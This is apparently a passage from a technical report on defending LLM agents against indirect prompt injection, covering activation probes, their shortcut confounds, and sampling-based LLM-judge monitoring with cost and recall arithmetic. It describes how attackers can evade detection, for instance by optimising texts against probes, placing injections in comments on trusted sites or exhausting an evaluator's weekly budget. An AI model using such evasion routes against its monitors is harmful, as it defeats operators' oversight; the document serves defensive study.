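In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simpler probes for agents. Their linear probe takes one layer's activation vector from just before the agent replies and predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injection. They tested it on AgentDojo with eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

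The team measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probes reached 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. These results are slightly optimistic because the team picked each model's best layer using the same test.

Dong and colleagues also tried a response to alarms that adds little computation. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the application starts the agent's reasoning with a short warning about injections. On some of the hardest AgentDojo attacks, this cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47 to 3 percent. The agent completed 69 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 66 percent without the defence and 54 percent when the warning appeared at every step. Across six models, the probe-triggered warning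 reduced completed harmless tasks by at most 6 percentage points. A false alarm therefore does much less damage than it would if the application blocked the tool result.

### A re-test with harmless twins

High scores on such tests can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, re-tested probes trained by Dong and colleagues' method. The usual test compares moments when an agent has just received an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. The two groups also differ in position and length, because attacks arrive at predictable points and make tool results longer. A simple classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

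Kale and Vishwanath therefore matched each attack with three harmless cases:

1. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection.
2. A look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice.
3. A harmless instruction is a request meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

They also trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the benign examples. The table gives median percentages over six open models. The first four rows use the default threshold of 0.5. The last row covers attacks the agent obeyed, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

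| Measure | Familiar apps: standard | Familiar apps: new training | New apps: standard | New apps: new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks without formatting caught | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| Successful attacks caught, stricter threshold | 79 | 95 | 80 | 82 |

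The new training data removed most of the false alarms, but at the default threshold it also made the probes miss many unformatted attacks in new applications. In familiar applications, most of the improvement in the last row came from fitting the probe differently, which alone raised the share caught from 79 to 91 percent.

When a judge checks everything the probe flags, false alarms determine the judge's expense and delay. With attacks in 1 percent of tool outputs, the standard probe flagged 315,000 of every million outputs in familiar applications at the default threshold, and the retrained probe flagged 74,000. If GPT-5.6 Luna were the judge and wrote rationales for 2,000-token texts, it would cost about $291 per million outputs screened with the standard probe and $68 with the retrained one. A judge that takes 1.5 seconds would add an average of about 0.47 seconds per output with the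 standard probe and 0.11 seconds with the retrained one.

Kale and Vishwanath also compared the retrained probe with a lightweight text classifier based on word statistics. When they set the threshold on a new application's own traffic, the classifier caught 87 percent of successful attacks and the probe caught 74 percent. When they carried over the threshold from the training applications, the classifier caught only 38 percent and the probe 82 percent. They didn't compare the probes with trained encoders such as Prompt Guard 2, so it is unclear whether a probe detects injections better than a good encoder.

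*BASIS* (2026) applies probes to the model's attention while the model processes the prompt, and reports almost perfect detection for every model and task tested. The paper describes detection as saturated in its setting, so the test may be too easy to show how the probes would perform with real agents.

Attackers who target the probe are a further problem. Kale and Vishwanath cite earlier research showing that attackers can optimise a text so that the model's activations look harmless. Dong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them. Their probes still scored above 0.99 on the two models tested, but those attacks were optimised to fool the agent, not the probe.

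### Access and retraining

A probe needs the main model's activations, so an operator can use one only if it runs the model itself and its serving software exposes the activations. Prefix caching complicates probes that use every token, because the server doesn't recompute activations for cached text. The operator would have to store the probe's results for that text too.

Each model also needs its own probe. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on the base versions of four models and applied them to the chat versions. Three worked almost as well as new probes trained on the chat versions, but for Gemma 3, recall at a 1 percent false positive rate was 18 percent, compared with 75 percent for a new probe. An operator who updates the model but keeps the old probe could lose most of its protection without any error message.

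Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, offer a way to estimate how many labelled examples a new probe needs. They define error as 1 − AUROC and find that it falls towards a floor as labels increase:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B ÷ (B + labels × √model size)

Model size is in billions of parameters, and B is a constant that depends on the task and the model family. The floor is lower for larger models. For probes that judge whether statements are true in the Qwen2.5 family, B is 3,400 and the floor for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 0.10. The formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000.

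Injection probes may need a different number of examples, since Wu and Wei's injection task is to judge whether a hidden request is harmful, not whether the text contains an injection. But their examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that determine the label, which removes shortcuts such as length. Other teams' good results with a few hundred examples may partly reflect such shortcuts.

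Retraining can be cheap if the operator keeps its labelled texts and runs them through the new model. Kale and Vishwanath used about 170 GPU-hours for six models, including about 23,000 agent runs per model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is under $60 per model, though the labels could cost much more if people have to write them.

Customers of closed models depend on the provider for these probes. Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, including Claude Code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini, but a customer can't determine from that alone whether they screen for injections. A customer who can't obtain the activations can't train a probe for its own tools or choose the probe's threshold.

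Dong and colleagues found one possible substitute. They ran transcripts from other agents through Qwen3-8B, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detected injections about as well as the probes trained on those agents' own activations. But this requires running a second model, which would take about 10 seconds for the earlier 40-call task even with perfect prefix caching, compared with 0.8 seconds for an encoder classifier.

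## Scanning only a sample of the traffic

Sampling leaves most texts unscanned, whereas a cascade runs a cheap detector on every text. The cost of scanning is therefore proportional to the sampling rate, the share of traffic that the operator scans. In the earlier example, a sampling rate of 10 percent would cut the cost of judging a million 2,000-token texts with GPT-5.6 Luna from $924 to about $92.

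Operators sample either for protection or for measurement. When they sample for protection, the detector blocks the attacks it finds in the sample, and all other texts pass through. When they sample for measurement, a cheap detector already screens everything, and an expensive judge checks a share of the traffic to find what the detector misses. In both cases, the sampling rate doesn't determine whether anyone waits for the verdict, as LaunchDarkly's *A practical guide for LLM observability, AI evaluation, and real-time quality monitoring* points out.

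### The chance of catching an attack

With sampling rate s and recall r, the chances are:

chance of catching one attack = s × r

chance of catching at least one of k independent attacks = 1 − (1 − s × r)ᵏ

For a detector with 90 percent recall, this gives:

| Sampling rate | One attack caught | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 | Average attacks that pass before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
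| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 36% | 110 |
| 10% | 9% | 61% | 99% | 10 |
| 50% | 45% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1 |

An operator who scans a random 10 percent of traffic will almost certainly get an alarm during a campaign of 50 attacks, but about ten attacks will get through first. Random sampling can therefore reveal a campaign, but it seldom stops a single irreversible action, such as a payment, and never does if the verdict arrives after the action has been taken.

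Running a cheap detector on every text usually stops more attacks for the same money than running an expensive one on a sample. Scanning a million long texts with the hosted Prompt Guard 2 costs $60. For the same amount, Luna could judge about 65,000 of them and, at 90 percent recall, would catch 6 percent of all attacks. An encoder that scanned every text and caught only half the attacks would stop more than eight times as many. The sampled judge would catch more only if the encoder were very poorly suited to the traffic, as Protect AI's was on AgentDojo.

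The 99 percent figure for campaigns is optimistic because real attacks are not independent. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections they collected, and a detector that misses one copy of a template will probably miss the rest. If a detector always catches 90 percent of templates and never catches the others, the chance of catching any of 50 copies of one template is about 90 percent, and scanning more of the traffic can't raise it.

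Staff also have to tell the true alarms from the false ones. In a service that reads 100,000 texts a day, scanning a 10 percent sample with a 1 percent false positive rate produces about 100 false alarms a day. A campaign of 50 attacks adds four or five true ones. The daily count already varies by about ten up or down, so the increase wouldn't stand out unless staff grouped the alarms by source or wording.

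For agents, the chance of catching an attack depends on whether the operator samples single tool results or whole tasks. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, samples by trace, the record of all the steps in a request, so its judge checks either every step or none. If an attacker plants five injections in pages that an agent will visit, sampling 10 percent of tool results independently gives a 38 percent chance of catching at least one, while sampling 10 percent of traces gives a 10 percent chance. But a judge that receives the whole trace can detect attacks that spread over several steps.

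Fiddler's software also chooses traces by a hash, so two evaluation rules with the same sampling rate check the same traces. At a 10 percent rate, adding another detector would improve recall within the sample but leave the other 90 percent of traces unscanned.

### Scanning risky texts more often

Risk-weighted sampling gives some texts a higher rate than others. An operator might scan more of the content from unknown sources, more of the pages that the application has never seen before, and everything that the agent reads shortly before it uses a tool with outside effects. The expected-loss rule is to scan a text if:

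chance of attack × recall × loss > cost of scan + false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a judge costs $0.0009 per scan, has 90 percent recall and flags 1 percent of benign texts, and each false alarm wastes $1 of someone's time. The expected cost of a scan is then about 1.1 cents, nearly all of it from false alarms. If an agent is about to pay a $500 invoice and 1 in 10,000 invoices contains an attack, a scan is worth running because it avoids an average loss of 4.5 cents. If only 1 in 124,000 contains an attack, the scan avoids less than 0.4 cents, which doesn't cover its cost.

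The lower figure comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who found injections in 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages on the public web. It is only a rough guide for a particular agent. They searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they missed attacks with unusual wording. But many of the injections they found aim only to identify bots or protect a site's content. More than half of those that site owners had placed were in HTTP headers, which are technical data a server sends with a page. An agent may never pass these headers to its model. The models they tested obeyed the injections at most 8 percent of the time.

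Injections also cluster, with an average of 34 affected pages per host in the same data. An operator who confirms one attack from a host therefore has good reason to scan everything from that host.

The expected-loss rule treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but an attacker who learns the weights can change it. If an operator scans 50 percent of pages from unknown sites and 1 percent from well-known ones, an attacker can cut the chance of detection from 45 to 0.9 percent by posting the injection as a comment on a well-known site. Attackers already use this route. About a fifth of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main web archive were in comments, job advertisements and other material posted by outsiders.

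Scanning every kind of text at some minimum random rate limits how much an attacker can gain this way. Weights based on the action are harder to avoid than weights based on the source, since an attacker who wants a payment has to make the agent use the payment tool. Suppose a hijacked payment is worth $1,000 to an attacker and a hijacked email $100. Scanning before every payment with 90 percent recall reduces the attacker's average gain from attempting a payment to $100, the same as from an unscanned email. If emails were scanned too, the attacker could still gain an average of $100 per attempt by targeting payments.

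### How many samples it takes to measure misses

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why random sampling is a poor way to measure recall when attacks are rare. Only the attacks in the sample carry information about recall, so the number of texts needed grows as attacks become rarer. For a 95 percent confidence interval, their result becomes:

texts needed ≈ 3.84 × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (margin² × attack rate)

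The miss rate is 1 − recall, so it has the same margin. With attacks at 1 in 10,000 and a true miss rate of 10 percent, the operator needs:

| Margin of error | Attacks in the sample | Texts in the sample | Cost with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 350,000 | $320 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 1.4 million | $1,280 |
| ±2 points | 864 | 8.6 million | $7,990 |

Smaller samples can give false reassurance. The judge might check 10,000 texts that an encoder has passed and find no attacks. But even if the encoder caught nothing, a sample of that size would contain no attacks 37 percent of the time.

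### Sampling near the threshold

An operator can find more misses for the same money by choosing texts whose scores fall just below the encoder's threshold. Suppose an encoder with a threshold of 0.5 scores a million texts, including 100 attacks:

| Encoder's score | Attacks | Benign texts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (blocked) | 80 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 15 | 40,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 949,900 |

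The encoder misses 20 attacks. If the operator can judge 50,000 of the texts that passed, a random sample of that size contains one missed attack on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. With the same number of judgments, the operator can instead check every text that scored between 0.1 and 0.5 and about 10,000 texts from the lowest-scoring group. This finds at least 15 of the missed attacks if the judge makes no errors.

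To estimate the total, the operator has to correct for the unequal rates:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ sampling rate) over the missed attacks found

Each attack found in the middle group counts once. An attack found in the lowest group counts 95 times, because the judge checked only 1 in 95 of those texts. The estimate is correct on average, but about 95 percent of the time the judge finds nothing in the lowest group, and the operator estimates 15 misses instead of 20. The rest of the time, the judge finds at least one attack there, and the estimate rises to 110 or more.

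*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) describes a more careful version of this method for image classifiers that look for rare objects. The software alternates between collecting labels for a few images and using them to improve its estimate of how likely an image with a given score is to be a true match. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods for the same accuracy. For rare categories, it initially samples only the highest-scoring images. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undercount misses, but accept the bias because the estimates vary much less.

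That trade-off is riskier for injections than for rare birds, because an attacker who has tested a text against the detector may get its score well below the threshold, where this kind of sampling seldom selects texts. Operators should therefore keep sampling some low-scoring texts at random, even though this rarely finds anything.

### When the judge is wrong

The sample sizes above assume that every label is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' SCOUT test, GPT-4o missed 11.8 percent of attacks and flagged 2.1 percent of benign texts. A judge with those error rates would find 122 of the 138 attacks in a sample of 1.4 million texts and raise about 29,000 false alarms. Reviewing the alarms at a minute each would take a person nearly 500 hours, which costs far more than the scans.

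Skipping the review would make the measurement worthless. If the encoder actually catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of benign texts, and the two detectors make independent errors, the encoder would flag only about 400 of the judge's 29,000 alarms. Its recall would then appear to be 1.4 percent. Even on easier traffic, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall below about 1 in 11,000 for real attacks to outnumber false alarms.

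Making the judge stricter doesn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five similar labelled examples with each text, it missed only 2.7 percent of attacks but flagged 13.3 percent of benign texts.

The wording of the judge's prompt can change the result even more. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests several prompts for Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of indirect injections. With the basic prompt, the model caught 11 percent of attacks and flagged 1.4 percent of benign texts. With a prompt that cast it as a security analyst, it caught 93 percent of attacks but flagged 18.9 percent of benign texts. An operator who rewrites the judge's prompt could therefore see the attack count jump with no change in the traffic. The count also omits attacks that both the judge and the encoder miss, which makes the encoder look better than it is.

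To deal with false alarms in their web survey, Google's researchers searched for common attack phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and then reviewed the results by hand. This keeps the review manageable, but the researchers note that it may miss attacks with unusual wording.

Because real attacks are scarce, a team can test with simulated ones. A test with 138 simulated attacks gives the same ±5-point margin as a random sample of 1.4 million texts, but the result applies only to attacks like those the team wrote. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* (Mola, Guo and Potts) describes how the monitoring company Datadog combines simulated attacks with real traces from its own agents. The traces contain unusual cases that scripted attacks missed.

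### Sampling in monitoring products

Several monitoring products can run an LLM judge on a sample of logged requests. Braintrust's *How to detect and test for prompt injection in production LLM apps* (2026) recommends scoring 1 to 10 percent of logs for high-traffic applications and 50 to 100 percent for low-traffic or critical ones. The scoring happens after logging, so it adds no latency, but a separate guardrail has to block injections. Braintrust's alerts respond to individual flagged requests, not to a rise in their number, so an operator who wants to spot attack campaigns needs another system to track the rate. The guide's only accuracy figures come from a test of 30 prompts.

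Fiddler's sampling feature is in private preview. The company recommends scoring at least 1,000 traces per monitoring period, with a sampling rate of at least 1 percent. That may be enough to track general answer quality, but if 1 trace in 10,000 contains an attack, nine out of ten 1,000-trace samples will contain none. Fiddler advises customers to score every trace when they use an evaluator as a guardrail.

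According to AWS's *Create online evaluation*, developers can sample from 0.01 to 100 percent of an agent's sessions, and the console defaults to 10 percent. A sampling rate of 1.0 means 1 percent in AWS's Python toolkit, but a rate of 1 means every request in Braintrust's settings, so a developer who copied a rate unchanged from Braintrust to AWS would check a hundredth of the intended traffic.

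LangSmith, a monitoring product from LangChain, comes closest to risk-weighted sampling. It filters requests before applying the sampling rate, and can select those that call a particular tool or received a certain score from another evaluator. An operator could therefore evaluate every request that uses the payment tool, a large share of those that a cheap detector scored near its threshold, and 1 percent of the rest. When an evaluator reaches its weekly spending limit, LangSmith pauses it until Monday unless someone raises the limit. An attacker who flooded the application with requests early in the week might exhaust the budget and then attack unobserved.

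Datadog's *LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluator Templates* includes a prompt injection judge, and its *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators* describes how customers set the sampling rate and filters. By default, the template also counts jailbreaks and malicious code as injections, so its results can overstate how common injections are. Splunk offers a similar judge and warns that the model provider's own content filter may block the evaluation request. The blocked requests would mostly contain attacks, so the remaining sample would be biased towards harmless text. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers sampled quality and safety checks.

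Little has been published about sampled scanning in production. According to Braintrust's *Sampling rate*, Dropbox runs an LLM judge on a sample of production queries, but it does this to catch declines in quality, not injections. At Datadog, a detector called AI Guard checks every request synchronously, while separate continuous evaluations look for injections and other problems. Mola and colleagues don't give a sampling rate for those evaluations. None of these sources reports how many injections sampling has found in production or how many attacks the inline detector missed.
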